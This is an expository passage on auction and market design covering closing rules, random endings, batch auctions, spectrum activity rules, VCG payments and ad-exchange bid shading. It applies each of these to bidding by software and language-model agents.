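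### Testing the closing rule in a laboratory

Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, dealt with self-selection by randomly assigning people to a closing rule. Each auction had two bidders with private values between $6 and $10, who received their winnings in cash. They bid in an early stage until neither wanted to bid again, then had one chance to bid late. Under the soft close, a late bid that arrived reopened the early stage.

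The experiment had two versions of the hard close, one in which late bids arrived 80% of the time, as they did under the soft close, and one in which they always arrived. At first, about 40% of bidders bid late under each of the three rules. The table shows what had happened by the 18th auction, and how closely the price at the end of the early stage came to predict the final price.

| Closing rule | Bidders bidding late by auction 18 | Early price as a share of final price, with experience |
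|---|---|---|
| Soft close, 80% of late bids arrive | about 10% | over 90% |
| Hard close, 80% of late bids arrive | about 50% | about 70% |
| Hard close, all late bids arrive | about 80% | under 50% |

The closing rule alone was enough to produce the kind of gap in last-minute bidding seen between eBay and Amazon, since the bidders were otherwise alike. Values were private, so people bid at the last minute even when they had no expert knowledge to protect.

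Sniping was more common under the hard close where all bids arrived than under the one where some got lost. It should have been less common if bidders had been waiting mainly in the hope that a rival's bid would get lost. This suggests that people were mostly sniping to beat rivals who raised only when outbid. Software agents don't forget an auction or get called away, so they are more reliable than people and have a stronger reason to snipe under a hard close. In September 2000 the automated sniping service eSnipe lost 4.5% of its bids, compared with the roughly 20% that people in the survey reported.

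The soft close also raised slightly more revenue than the other rules and slightly more often gave the item to the person who valued it more. Some of the damage from sniping came from lost bids. Among experienced bidders under a hard close, the person who valued the item more won 98% of auctions when all bids arrived and 88% when some got lost. Ariely and colleagues caution against applying these figures to real auctions, since losses would be smaller with more bidders or more reliable bidding.

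With experience, people's median final bid rose to their full value under both hard closes but stayed below it under the soft close, where a leading bidder has no reason to go higher until someone outbids them. The price is still about right, because it depends on the second-highest value. But a designer who wants to know the winner's true maximum won't learn it from a soft close. The principal may welcome this if the platform could use that maximum to set next week's minimum price.

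### Closing rules with language-model bidders

The September 2026 version of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with AI agents. Three GPT-4o agents bid by proxy over ten periods, with private values between $0 and $99. In each of the first nine, they took turns in a random order to raise their maximum bid or hold. In the tenth, they decided simultaneously. The soft close added another period whenever a bid in the last period produced a new leader.

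The researchers treated the eventual winner's last increase to its maximum as the decisive bid. Under the hard close, this bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under the soft close, it came in that period in only 2 of 30, and during an extension in one more. The median decisive bid came in the last period under the hard close and between the fifth and sixth periods under the soft close. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 30 auctions per rule.

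The result is good evidence that a closing rule can change when language-model agents bid, but weaker evidence of why they wait. An agent that raised its maximum a little in every period would count as a late bidder, and so would one that stayed silent until the end. The prompts also called the sale an eBay auction, so GPT-4o may have drawn on what people have written about sniping there. That could explain some of the late bidding under the hard close, though not why the soft close reduced it.

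Shah and colleagues tested only GPT-4o in these auctions, and it is an old model. Current models may more accurately calculate the benefit of waiting, which would probably make sniping more common under a hard close and rarer under a soft one. Shah and colleagues emphasize the direction of the effect, not its size.

### What a soft close costs

A soft close can make an auction run long. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents raise the price by $1 at a time, and each waits until the end of a ten-minute extension before bidding. Going from $50 to $90 would take 40 extensions, or almost seven hours. People rarely did this on Amazon. Only 28 of the 240 auctions in Roth and Ockenfels's sample ran past their scheduled end, and in 26 of those only one person had bid in the ten minutes before the scheduled end. But software doesn't get tired, and an agent might drag out an auction to get a rival's principal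 to give up.

The designer can limit the number of extensions by requiring larger bid increments during them, or can make each extension shorter. An agent that can answer in seconds doesn't need ten minutes. But each extension has to be long enough for the slowest bidder the designer wants to keep, and an agent that needs its principal's approval to bid higher may need hours. If the designer instead sets a latest possible end time, that time becomes a new hard close, and agents can snipe just before it.

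Experts may also avoid soft closes. Roth and Ockenfels expect bidders who can identify valuable items to prefer auctions with a hard close, where they can protect what they know. An antiques seller who chooses a soft close could therefore lose the best-informed bidders, and other bidders would then learn nothing from them. So Roth and Ockenfels don't recommend one rule for every seller. For private-value goods, their theory favours the soft close, because sniping causes some bids to be lost. For goods that need an expert's eye, the better rule depends on whether enough experts would still bid under a soft close.

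US spectrum auctions use a different remedy for late bidding, activity rules, which stop companies from entering only near the end.

### Random endings

A designer can also discourage waiting by making the end unpredictable. Suppose that from six o'clock the platform has a 10% chance of closing the auction at the end of each minute, that all bids arrive, and that Ben's agent needs until the next minute to reply. If Ana's agent bids in the first minute, she has a 10% chance of gaining $49 because the auction closes before Ben's agent can answer, and otherwise she gains $9. Her average gain is $13. If her agent waits one more minute, it has a 10% chance of missing the auction, and her average gain falls to $11.70.

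So waiting another minute isn't worthwhile once the random phase has started. But waiting for the phase to start is, because bidding earlier gains the bidder only $9. The random ending moves the rush of bids to six o'clock but doesn't spread them over the whole auction.

The random phase also has to be long enough. If it could last at most ten minutes, Ana's agent could wait until the tenth to bid, when the auction is certain to close before Ben's agent replies. The auction would get that far only 39% of the time, but her average gain would be about $19, more than the $13 from bidding at once. With a limit of 30 minutes, waiting for the last minute would gain her only about $2 on average.

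Some financial markets already use random timing. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes Turquoise, a London Stock Exchange platform that runs an auction at a random moment every few seconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites an earlier proposal by Farmer and Skouras to randomise how long such auctions last. These examples show that random timing is practical, but neither the eBay–Amazon comparison nor the two experiments on closing rules included a random ending, so the argument that one would stop agents sniping rests mainly on calculations like Ana's.

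Bidders also have to trust the platform not to close the auction when a favoured bidder is ahead. An outside source of random numbers that everyone can check would help.

### A single sealed round

If everyone submits one sealed bid, nobody can respond to anyone else, so an agent gains nothing by waiting. When everyone snipes, an auction with a hard close is in effect a sealed auction that lasts a few seconds, with the added risk that bids get lost. If a designer expects this, a real sealed round is simpler and more reliable.

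In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, a sealed second-price round had the lowest revenue of the formats tested and was the least likely to give the item to the person who valued it more, although in theory it should work very well for private-value goods. Median revenue was 97.2% of the second-highest value, compared with 100% under the soft close. The main problem seems to have been inexperience. For about the first seven auctions, people bid well below their values, and in a sealed round they couldn't raise a bid that turned out to be too low. With practice, the median bid rose to the bidder's full value.

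Agents that understand the payment rule from the start, as Llama 4 Scout seemed to in Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions, would not need this practice. A sealed round therefore suits a market of capable agents better than a market that also admits weak ones.

A sealed round stops rivals from copying an expert's bid. It is less attractive when the item has a common value, because it also stops bidders from correcting their own estimates by watching each other. The designer has to decide which effect matters more.

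### Batch auctions for machine-speed traders

Stock exchanges mostly match orders as they arrive, so no closing time separates early orders from late ones. But traders can still profit by acting before others can respond. Suppose a firm offers shares at $10.00, and news then makes them worth $10.05. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while faster traders try to buy at the old price, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first.

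*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a measurement of these races by Aquilina and colleagues. The races accounted for about 20% of trading volume in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and cost investors about half a basis point, or £5 for every £100,000 traded. That is still about a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade.

In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a second, and clears them all at a single price. A tiny speed advantage rarely decides who trades. If several traders want the $10.00 shares in the same batch, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up towards $10.05.

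*Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, works out how much a slower trader benefits. Suppose news arrives at a random time, one trader is *d* milliseconds slower than another, and each batch lasts *L* milliseconds. The two orders fall into the same batch with probability (*L* − *d*)/*L*, and *Libra* assumes that each trader then has an equal chance of winning. The slower trader therefore wins with probability

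½ × (*L* − *d*)/*L*.

In continuous trading, a trader who is one millisecond slower than a rival always loses the race. When orders are processed in batches, the same trader wins 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches, about 33% with three-millisecond batches and 49.5% with 100-millisecond batches. Batches longer than 100 milliseconds barely improve fairness and make everyone wait longer.

In *Experiments in high-frequency trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) compared the two systems in a laboratory market where people could pay for a faster connection. With batch auctions, traders spent less on speed and took less advantage of each other's outdated offers. Transaction costs were also lower, and the gap between buying and selling prices was steadier.

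Field evidence is less clear. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that after the switch, the volume of waiting orders more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a direct interest in the outcome. Academic research on the same switch found the opposite, with fewer visible orders and higher trading costs. The switch also came during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, so a before-and-after comparison could easily mislead.

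Batching also slows price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what something is worth. Aldridge argues that this drawback replaces the harm of a speed race. An urgent trader waits half an interval on average, and nobody sees a new price until the batch clears. However, *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* cites a study of German electricity trading data, which found that batch auctions would bring prices closer to the underlying value, though they would reduce the volume traded. Aldridge also cites a theoretical result by Madhavan that pooling orders can keep a market open when some traders know so much more than others that continuous trading would stop. That is a considerable advantage in markets where hidden information is the main problem.

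Major stock exchanges had not adopted the proposal by the time of *Minimalist Market Design*. One reason, according to work by Budish and colleagues cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, is that exchanges earn money by selling faster access.

Markets for language-model agents could use the same idea over longer intervals. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, customer agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. A platform with such agents could collect proposals for a minute and deliver them together, so that businesses wouldn't benefit from replying a few seconds sooner. This would help customers only if their agents then compared the proposals instead of accepting the first one listed.

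## Requiring agents to stay active early on

A soft close removes the profit from sniping when one camera is for sale, but it does much less in a sale of hundreds of items, such as a government auction of radio spectrum. Each licence lets a phone company use certain frequencies in one region, and all the licences stay open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. This helps bidders, since a company outbid in Denver may want to try for Phoenix. But it also lets a company stay silent for weeks while its rivals' bids keep the sale open. The company can watch which regions they compete for and still have plenty of time to bid.

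An activity rule keeps bidders from holding back by making them use their bidding rights or lose them. Ausubel and Baranov (2014), in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, call such rules the most fundamental innovation of the first US spectrum auctions. Without them, they argue, bidders would hide their intentions until the end, as snipers do on eBay.

### The eligibility formula

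The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned spectrum since 1994. It measures each licence in bidding units, which typically depend on the population covered and the amount of spectrum. A bidder's eligibility is the largest number of units it may bid for. Its activity in a round is the total size of the licences on which it already holds the highest bid or places a new one. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, give the formula that connects them:

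*next eligibility* = min(*current eligibility*, *activity* ÷ *required percentage*).

Suppose an agent has eligibility of 100, the required percentage is 80%, and the agent is active on licences totalling 40 units. Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives 50, which is less than 100, so the agent enters the next round with eligibility of 50. It can't get the other 50 units back. To keep all 100, it would have needed activity of at least 80. If an agent does nothing for a round, its eligibility drops to zero and it is out of the auction.

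The required percentage determines how much demand an agent can hide without penalty. In the FCC's "C block" sale, which ran for more than 180 rounds from December 1995 to May 1996, the requirement was 60% in the early rounds, then 80%, then 95%. An agent with an eligibility of 100 could therefore hide 40 units of demand at first, then 20, then 5. Later sales began at 80%. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) proposed starting that 2026 sale at 95%, which would leave agents very little room to hide demand.

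### Parking

The formula counts only how much an agent bids on. An agent can therefore use a tactic known as parking, in which it keeps its eligibility by bidding on licences it doesn't want while hiding its interest in the ones it does.

The best-known case involves the phone company GTE. In December 1994, 30 bidders began competing for 99 licences, on which they eventually spent over $7 billion, according to *Up in the Air* (2017), the GTE team's own account of its strategy. David Salant, a consultant to the company, wrote that the team parked in the early rounds. Bajari and Yeo report that its aim was to obscure which licences GTE valued most and to lower their final prices. This is good evidence of why GTE parked, but it doesn't establish how much the company saved.

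Parking cost GTE little because the minimum opening bid was zero. If an agent bids an opening price of *m* on a licence that is worthless to it, and the probability that nobody outbids it is *q*, parking costs it *q* × *m* on average. If *q* is 10% and parking makes the licence it really wants $1 million cheaper, parking is profitable as long as the opening price is below $10 million. If the opening price is zero, parking is profitable whenever it saves the agent any money on the licence it wants.

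The FCC now sets minimum opening bids, mainly to avoid many rounds at very low prices. In its final procedures for Auction 113, the FCC (2025) rejected two companies' requests for higher minimums because opening bids above the market price would leave licences unsold. The highest rate it adopted was $0.05 per megahertz per person covered, so a 10-megahertz licence covering two million people would open at $1 million. In a large 2006 sale, bidders paid an average of about $0.54 by the same measure. The two sales offered different spectrum, but the comparison suggests that parking is still fairly safe in the first rounds and becomes risky only as prices climb.

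Limits on withdrawing bids also make parking riskier. C block bidders could withdraw bids as often as they liked, but the FCC's later sales allowed withdrawals in only two rounds. In Auction 113, a bidder could ask to drop a licence, but the request would be rejected if nobody else still wanted that licence. The FCC warned bidders that once the system had accepted their demand for a licence, they might have to buy it.

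These measures work best for unpopular licences, but a clever agent will park its bids on licences where rivals are almost certain to outbid it. In Canada's 2014 sale, some small regional companies bid on heavily contested licences outside the areas they served, possibly to keep their eligibility while prices in their own areas stayed low.

### Holding agents to their earlier choices

A revealed-preference rule looks at which items an agent chose, as well as how many. Suppose an agent chose package *S* in an earlier round and now asks for package *T*. If it chose honestly both times, *S* offered at least as much profit as *T* at the old prices, and *T* offers at least as much as *S* at the new ones. Adding these two conditions cancels out the agent's values, which the auctioneer doesn't know, and leaves a condition on prices alone:

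*rise in the price of S* ≥ *rise in the price of T*.

If the price of package *T* has risen by more than the price of package *S*, the auctioneer refuses the bid. *On the Economic Efficiency of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2015) states this rule for two packages, and *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (2015) derives it from the assumption that bidders maximise profit.

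For example, suppose North is a two-point licence (points are also called bidding units) that opens at $20 million, and South is a one-point licence that opens at $10 million. The table shows how a points rule with a 100% requirement and a revealed-preference rule treat four agents that each want one licence.

| Agent's first choice | New prices (North, South) | Agent now wants | Points rule | Revealed-preference rule |
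|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $25m, $30m | South | allows | blocks |
| South | $20m, $30m | North | blocks | allows |
| nothing | $25m, $15m | South | blocks | blocks |
| North | $45m, $20m | South | allows | allows |

The agent in the top row parked on North while wanting South. The points rule lets it switch to South because South is smaller. The revealed-preference rule blocks the switch because South's price has risen by $20 million and North's by only $5 million.

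The agent in the next row is honest. It values North at $50 million and South at $45 million, so at the opening prices it would make a profit of $35 million on South and only $30 million on North. Once South's price reaches $30 million, North is the better buy, but the agent no longer has enough points to bid on it.

These two rows illustrate Ausubel and Baranov's argument that points rules are too weak, because they allow parking, and too strong, because they sometimes block honest bids. Hauser (2012) notes that regulators usually try to avoid blocking honest bids by basing points on something like population, which they expect to track demand. How well this works depends on how accurately they predict demand.

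The third agent did not bid, which the revealed-preference rule treats as choosing a package that always costs nothing. It can therefore no longer bid on any licence whose price has risen since.

The bottom row shows the rule's main limit. This agent may also have parked on North, but North's price has risen faster, so its switch looks reasonable. An honest agent would switch in the same way if North were worth $15 million more to it than South. *Rate of Price Discovery in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2015) proves that bids pass the strict version of this rule exactly when some fixed set of values, not necessarily the agent's real ones, would explain them all. The rule therefore makes an agent bid as if it had one fixed set of values, which rules out many profitable lies but not all of them.

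The strict version also checks longer chains of choices. Suppose licences A, B and C each start at $10 million and an agent picks A. When the prices are $20 million, $20 million and $10 million, it picks B. When they are $20 million, $25 million and $15 million, it picks C. Any two of these choices pass the test, but the three together are inconsistent. The first choice implies that A is worth at least as much to the agent as B, and the second implies that B is worth at least $10 million more than C. A must therefore be worth at least $10 million more than C, but the third choice implies that it is worth at most $5 million more.

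Economists call the condition that excludes such chains the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A rule that checks only pairs of bids can leave a bidder with no legal move except dropping out. Ausubel and Baranov (2020), in *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions*, prove that the GARP rule never does this and always allows honest bids. It blocks the earlier bids that would later trap a bidder, because those bids already violate GARP. It is essentially the only rule that achieves both while also stopping bidders from demanding more of something as it becomes relatively more expensive. Computers can quickly check whether bids satisfy GARP.

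### The combinatorial clock auction

A company that wants licences for both New York and Washington may win only one, at a price that makes sense only for the pair. The combinatorial clock auction avoids this problem by accepting bids on packages, in two phases. In the first, the clock phase, the auctioneer raises prices round by round and each bidder names the package it wants. In the second, bidders submit sealed bids on as many packages as they like. The auctioneer picks the most valuable combination of bids, and prices follow the second-price idea. Britain, Canada, Austria and several other countries have sold spectrum this way.

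The activity rule connects the clock phase to the sealed round. If an agent's final clock choice is South alone when adding North would cost $20 million more, its sealed bid for the pair can't exceed its bid for South by more than $20 million. An agent that understates its demand early therefore risks losing the right to bid its true value later.

Truthful bidding is an equilibrium of this auction, but Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, call that equilibrium "rather tenuous". Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents each want one of two identical cameras, and the clock phase ends at $50 with each asking for one. The activity rule now prevents any sealed bid from changing who gets what. Ben's payment depends only on Ana's bids, so he can bid anything the rule allows for both cameras without affecting his own result, but his bid changes what Ana pays. She pays nothing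 if he bids $50 for one camera and $50 for the pair, but $40 if he raises his bid for the pair to $90.

So the truthful equilibrium requires Ben to bid honestly when he has no reason to prefer it. If Ana expects him to bid low on larger packages, extra units will cost her less than the clock price, and she gains by overstating her demand in the clock phase. If Ben wants her to pay more, he can overstate his own early demand, which raises the limits on his sealed bids, and her best response is to ask for less than she wants. In both cases the goods can end up with the wrong bidder.

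Real bidders have behaved very differently. In Britain's 2013 sale, Vodafone made sealed bids on 94 packages, and the extra amounts it offered for extra spectrum roughly matched its choices in the clock phase. Telefónica bid on six and offered very little for anything larger than what it won. In Austria the same year, three companies submitted more than 4,000 sealed bids, mostly on the largest packages allowed, which had little chance of winning. They paid about €2 billion in total, and Levin and Skrzypacz calculate that they would have paid €765 million if none of them had made sealed bids. With AI agents, an agent's training or prompt might determine choices that don't affect its own result, so prices could change when principals switch models.

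Bidders also run into the limits by accident. In 16 laboratory auctions with four bidders each, the activity rule capped 57% of the sealed bids below the bidder's true value for the package. These auctions captured 89.3% of the available value, compared with 98.5% for the older format without package bids. Part of the value was lost because people bid on only about eight of the 2,400 possible packages in the sealed round. In simulations that kept people's clock bids but had software bid on every package, as truthfully as the limits allowed, the auctions captured 95%. When the software also bid truthfully in the clock phase, they captured 100%, so inconsistent early bids accounted for a loss of about five percentage points.

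The British and Canadian sales show a similar pattern. On an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, the median British bidder scored 0.995 for the clock phase alone but 0.811 once the sealed bids were included. The median British sealed bid was 92% of the highest amount the rule allowed, and in Canada's 2014 sale a very large share were exactly at the limit. Nobody outside the companies knows their true values, so these figures don't prove that the rule constrained their bids. But Telefónica's bids were typically about 96% of their limits, so the rule may explain some of what looks like a choice to bid low.

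Honest bidders can also bid inconsistently, because companies have budgets, revise their estimates, and find it hard to compare thousands of packages. An AI agent should find the comparisons easier. However, if every bidder had software choose the most profitable package at each price, the clock phase would in effect be a sealed auction. Since another sealed auction follows it, the designer might as well hold just one.

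### Activity rules for AI agents

No published experiment appears to have compared AI agents with and without an activity rule, so the case for such a rule rests on theory and on evidence from people and firms. That evidence rarely isolates the rule's effect. For example, all four FCC sales that Bajari and Yeo studied had an activity rule, and several other rules changed from one sale to another.

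Some researchers have built agents that bid under such rules. The software bidder in *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information* (2024) plans by searching through possible moves, and it can never increase the number of items it is competing for. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a points rule for its simulated auctions, where agents learn by trial and error. Both papers seem to treat the rule as part of the setting rather than test it. The language-model bidders in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) competed for one item in a clock auction with the simplest activity rule, which is that a bidder that leaves can't return. That experiment varied how the prompt explained the rules but didn't include a version in which bidders could return.

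A designer can still adapt the spectrum rules with some confidence, because they remove options and don't depend on an agent's character. Suppose a factory's agent buys 1,000 brake pads over ten rounds from competing suppliers' agents. A supplier that wants the right to sell all 1,000 in the last round should have to offer most of them from the start. An offer should count as activity only if it is binding, so that the supplier must deliver if the buyer accepts. Otherwise, a language-model agent could keep its right to sell by sending messages about stock it may not have.

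The rule also has to cover every kind of offer. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (Kasberger and Teytelboym, 2024) identifies a gap in a format used in Denmark and Norway. In each round, a bidder names one main package and can add cheaper bids on others, but only the main bid affects what the bidder may do later. In the paper's example, two bidders compete for four identical lots worth $30 each to both of them, and neither may win more than three. If each adds a bid of $0 for two lots in the opening round, the auction ends at once and both get two lots for nothing. A bidder loses nothing by trying this, even if the other doesn't cooperate. Making the extra bids count under the rule would remove this option. Kasberger and Teytelboym found no sign that bidders in three Danish auctions had used the trick, but software that searches for profitable strategies might well find it.

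Limits on retraction matter more for software than for people, because an agent can make and withdraw thousands of offers with almost no effort. The brake pad market could allow each supplier two withdrawals, or let a supplier withdraw an offer only if another has replaced it, much as the FCC does with unwanted licences.

A supplier that goes silent should lose some of its rights, but silence may just mean a server has crashed. In the FCC's Auction 113, the system treated a missing bid as a request to drop the licence, which could reduce the bidder's eligibility. A bidder could protect itself by leaving an instruction to keep bidding up to a certain price, and the FCC promised not to publish these instructions even after the auction. An AI agent could do the same if its principal trusts the platform with its price limit.

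A version of the rule also works in one-to-one bargaining. Without it, Ana's agent, bargaining at the halfway price, could claim a false limit of $80 and raise it if that failed. Under the rule, a buyer that turns down a price can't later pay a higher one, so the $80 claim loses her the trade if the seller's cost is $85. Claiming $85 would still gain her more than telling the truth, so the rule reduces the gain from understatement but doesn't remove it.

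This rule could also prevent good deals, since bargainers often reach agreement by making concessions. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, longer conversations greatly helped sellers whose costs the buyer could see. Holding both sides to their early positions would probably remove some of that benefit. The rule makes more sense where many agents compete, because someone else usually gets the item when a bid is refused, whereas a refusal in a two-sided negotiation means no trade.

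### Agents that learn their value late

Revealed-preference rules assume that an agent's values stay the same throughout the auction. Suppose two licences, North and South, each cost $10 million, and an agent's principal thinks they are worth $40 million and $45 million. The agent chooses South. Prices then rise to $30 million for North and $20 million for South, and a survey shows that North is worth $75 million. North now offers a profit of $45 million and South only $25 million, but North's price has risen more, so the rule blocks the switch. The agent loses $20 million in potential profit even though it hid nothing. A points rule would have allowed the switch if the two licences had equal points.

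This is a serious drawback when items have a common value. A strict activity rule makes bidders reveal more of what they know, but may then forbid them from acting on what they learned from each other.

Spending limits, like those in Anthropic's office market, cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent with $60 to spend values one camera at $100 and another at $60. They cost $50 and $20, so it bids on the better one. The prices then rise to $70 and $45. The agent can no longer afford the better camera, but it could still make a $15 profit on the other. Because the cheaper camera's price has risen by $25 and the better one's by only $20, the rule bars the agent from switching, and it gets nothing. Ausubel and Baranov suggest relaxing the rule to allow for budgets. An agent could then justify some strategic switches by pretending to have a smaller budget, unless it had to declare its limit at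 the start.

A designer can also loosen the rule in the early rounds, as the FCC did when it began the C block sale at 60%, or give each agent waivers so that it can miss a round while it waits for a survey or its principal's approval. An agent could also use waivers to hide its interest for a while, so there should be few of them, and none near the end. The right number depends on how much agents still have to learn. A buyer of standard brake pads knows on the first day what they are worth and needs hardly any waivers. Bidders for an oil field may need several, and for them a points rule with a low early requirement is probably safer than strict consistency.

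## Choosing the payment rule

An activity rule can make Ana's agent bid early, but it can't make the agent bid what the camera is worth to her. Whether the agent does so depends on how much of the price its own bid determines.

Suppose the price is a mix, with a share *w* coming from the winner's own bid and the rest from the highest losing bid. Lowering a winning bid by $1 then saves *w* dollars. In a first-price auction *w* is 1, and in a second-price auction it is 0. Similarly, each side's statement counts for half in the halfway price from the bargaining example. Whenever *w* is above zero, an agent gains by bidding slightly below its value, because the only wins it gives up are those in which it would have paid almost its full value.

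### How far to shade in a first-price auction

Suppose *n* bidders have private values spread evenly between $0 and $200, and each knows only its own. Ana's value *v* is $100. Assume for now that every rival bids the same fraction *s* of its value. A bid of *b* beats one rival if that rival's value is below *b*/*s*, which has probability *b*/(200*s*). Ana's agent has to beat all *n* − 1 rivals, so her expected profit is

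(*v* − *b*) × (*b*/(200*s*))<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

Raising the bid by 1% makes a win about (*n* − 1)% more likely, but it also reduces the profit from winning by *b*/(*v* − *b*) percent. The best bid is where these two effects balance, at *b* = (*n* − 1)(*v* − *b*), or

*b* = (*n* − 1)/*n* × *v*.

The fraction *s* cancels out. If everyone bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value, nobody gains by bidding differently, so this is an equilibrium. With two bidders, Ana's agent bids $50, and with five it bids $80.

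An honest bid of $100 would earn her nothing. The $50 bid wins half the time, for an average gain of $25. Against four rivals, the $80 bid wins only one time in 16, for an average gain of $1.25. More competition therefore removes most of the gain from shading, even under the same payment rule.

In a second-price auction, Ana's agent would bid $100 and gain the same $25 or $1.25 on average. When assumptions like those above hold, the seller's average revenue is also the same under both rules, a result economists call revenue equivalence. The seller can then get honest bids without giving up revenue on average.

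Real bidders often have to guess how many rivals they face. Suppose Ana values a camera more than Ben does. If her agent expects one rival and bids $50, while Ben's expects four and bids $72, Ben gets the camera.

Guessing the competing bid well can be very profitable. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) gives the example of an advertiser that values an ad space at $10 when the next-highest bid is $1. Bidding $1.01 earns it $8.99. The paper also cites evidence of shading in sales of oil deposits, cattle and US government debt.

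Some designers already plan first-price markets for AI agents. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents bid for the right to do the next step of a task, then earn money from the bids their output attracts. The value of a step to an agent is this expected income minus its computing costs, and the paper notes that a rational agent must bid below that value to profit. It also cites a finding that such markets still work well when competition is strong enough.

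### Several units at one price

A seller with several identical items might charge every winner the highest losing bid. This gives large buyers a reason to hide how much they want, even though the rule resembles a second-price auction.

Suppose a seller has two cameras and charges the highest losing bid for each. Ana wants both, at $100 each, and Ben wants one, at $90. If Ana's agent bids honestly for both, it wins them at $90 each and she gains $20. If it bids for only one, there is no losing bid, so she and Ben each get a camera for nothing and she gains $100. Ana gains $80 more when her agent hides her interest in the second camera, even though Ben's agent is honest.

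Economists call this demand reduction, and two bidders can do it at once. Suppose Ben also wants two cameras, at $90 each. If both agents bid honestly, Ana gets both cameras and Ben gets nothing. If each instead bids its full value for one camera and $0 for the other, the highest losing bid is $0, and each gets a camera for free. Neither agent then gains by going back to bidding for two, so they can keep this up without exchanging messages. Ana's agent would have to outbid Ben's $90 and pay that price for both cameras, which would cut her gain from $100 to $20.

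An agent gains by giving up a unit when the fall in price, multiplied by the number of units it still buys, is more than the profit on the unit it gave up. An agent buying one of a thousand brake pads has almost no reason to do this, but one buying 400 has a strong reason. A large supplier can likewise hold back stock to raise the price of the rest.

### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

There is a payment rule that removes this incentive. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which take their name from William Vickrey and two later economists, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders:

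*payment* = *others' best total value without the winner* − *others' total value with the winner*.

In the earlier case where Ben wants only one camera, Ana pays $90 in total if she wins both, because Ben loses a camera worth $90 to him. If she bids for only one, Ben loses nothing and she pays nothing.

| Ana's agent bids for | Ana's gain at one uniform price | Ana's gain with VCG payments |
|---|---|---|
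| two cameras (honest) | $20 | $110 |
| one camera | $100 | $100 |

The same logic works for any number of items. Under this rule, an agent's profit equals its own value plus everyone else's reported value, minus an amount it can't influence. The auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, so an agent that reports honestly gets the outcome that maximises its profit. With one camera for sale, the rule is the second-price auction.

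Sellers rarely use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, partly because revenue can be very low. Suppose Ana bids $100 for a camera body alone, Ben bids $100 for a lens alone, and a dealer bids $100 for the pair but nothing for either item separately. Ana and Ben win, and each pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total value the others get. Without Ana, the best total for the others would be $100, and with her Ben still gets $100 of value, so she pays nothing. Ben pays nothing for the same reason. The seller therefore gives away both items, although the dealer offered $100 for them. If Ana had not bid, the seller would have made $100.

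Losing bidders can also profit by lying together. If the body and the lens are worth only $40 each to Ana and Ben, the dealer should win and pay $80. But if both agents claim $100, they win and pay nothing. A single buyer can do the same by sending two agents under different names, and a second software agent costs almost nothing to set up. The rule guarantees that honesty is best only for agents acting alone, so a platform that uses it has to know who controls each agent.

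The rule also requires a lot of information from bidders. Twenty different items can be combined into more than a million packages, and a bidder may have to tell the platform how much it values many of them.

These objections matter less inside one organisation. A company that divides computing time among its own agents knows who they are and doesn't need revenue from them, so VCG payments could suit it well.

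### How advertising programs learned to shade

When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange auctions the advertising space in milliseconds, and programs bid on behalf of advertisers. Most exchanges used second-price auctions until the late 2010s, and almost all the major ones had switched to first-price auctions by 2020. Sellers wanted to capture the gap between the top two bids, while advertisers suspected that exchanges were setting minimum prices after seeing the bids.

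*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) followed four groups of publishers on the Xandr exchange that switched auction formats at different times, and compared each group's prices with those of publishers that had not switched. Prices jumped after the switch and in most cases later fell back. If the bidding programs had shaded their bids correctly from the first day, prices should have settled at their new level straight away.

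| Publishers that switched | Earlier price per 1,000 ads | Initial rise, simple comparison | Initial rise, weighted comparison | Return to about the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global company, September 2017 | $0.61 | 73% | 43% | not within 10 weeks |
| European company A, September 2019 | $4.71 | 34% | 25% | about 10 weeks |
| European company B, April 2020 | $3.07 | 41% | 25% | about 15 weeks |
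| One site of company A, June 2020 | $1.42 | 63% | no clear rise | about 30 days (simple comparison) |

The weighted comparison is probably more reliable because it gives the most weight to publishers whose earlier prices had moved similarly to those of the group that switched. For companies A and B, it implies that winning bids started about 25% above the old price and then fell by roughly a fifth over two to four months.

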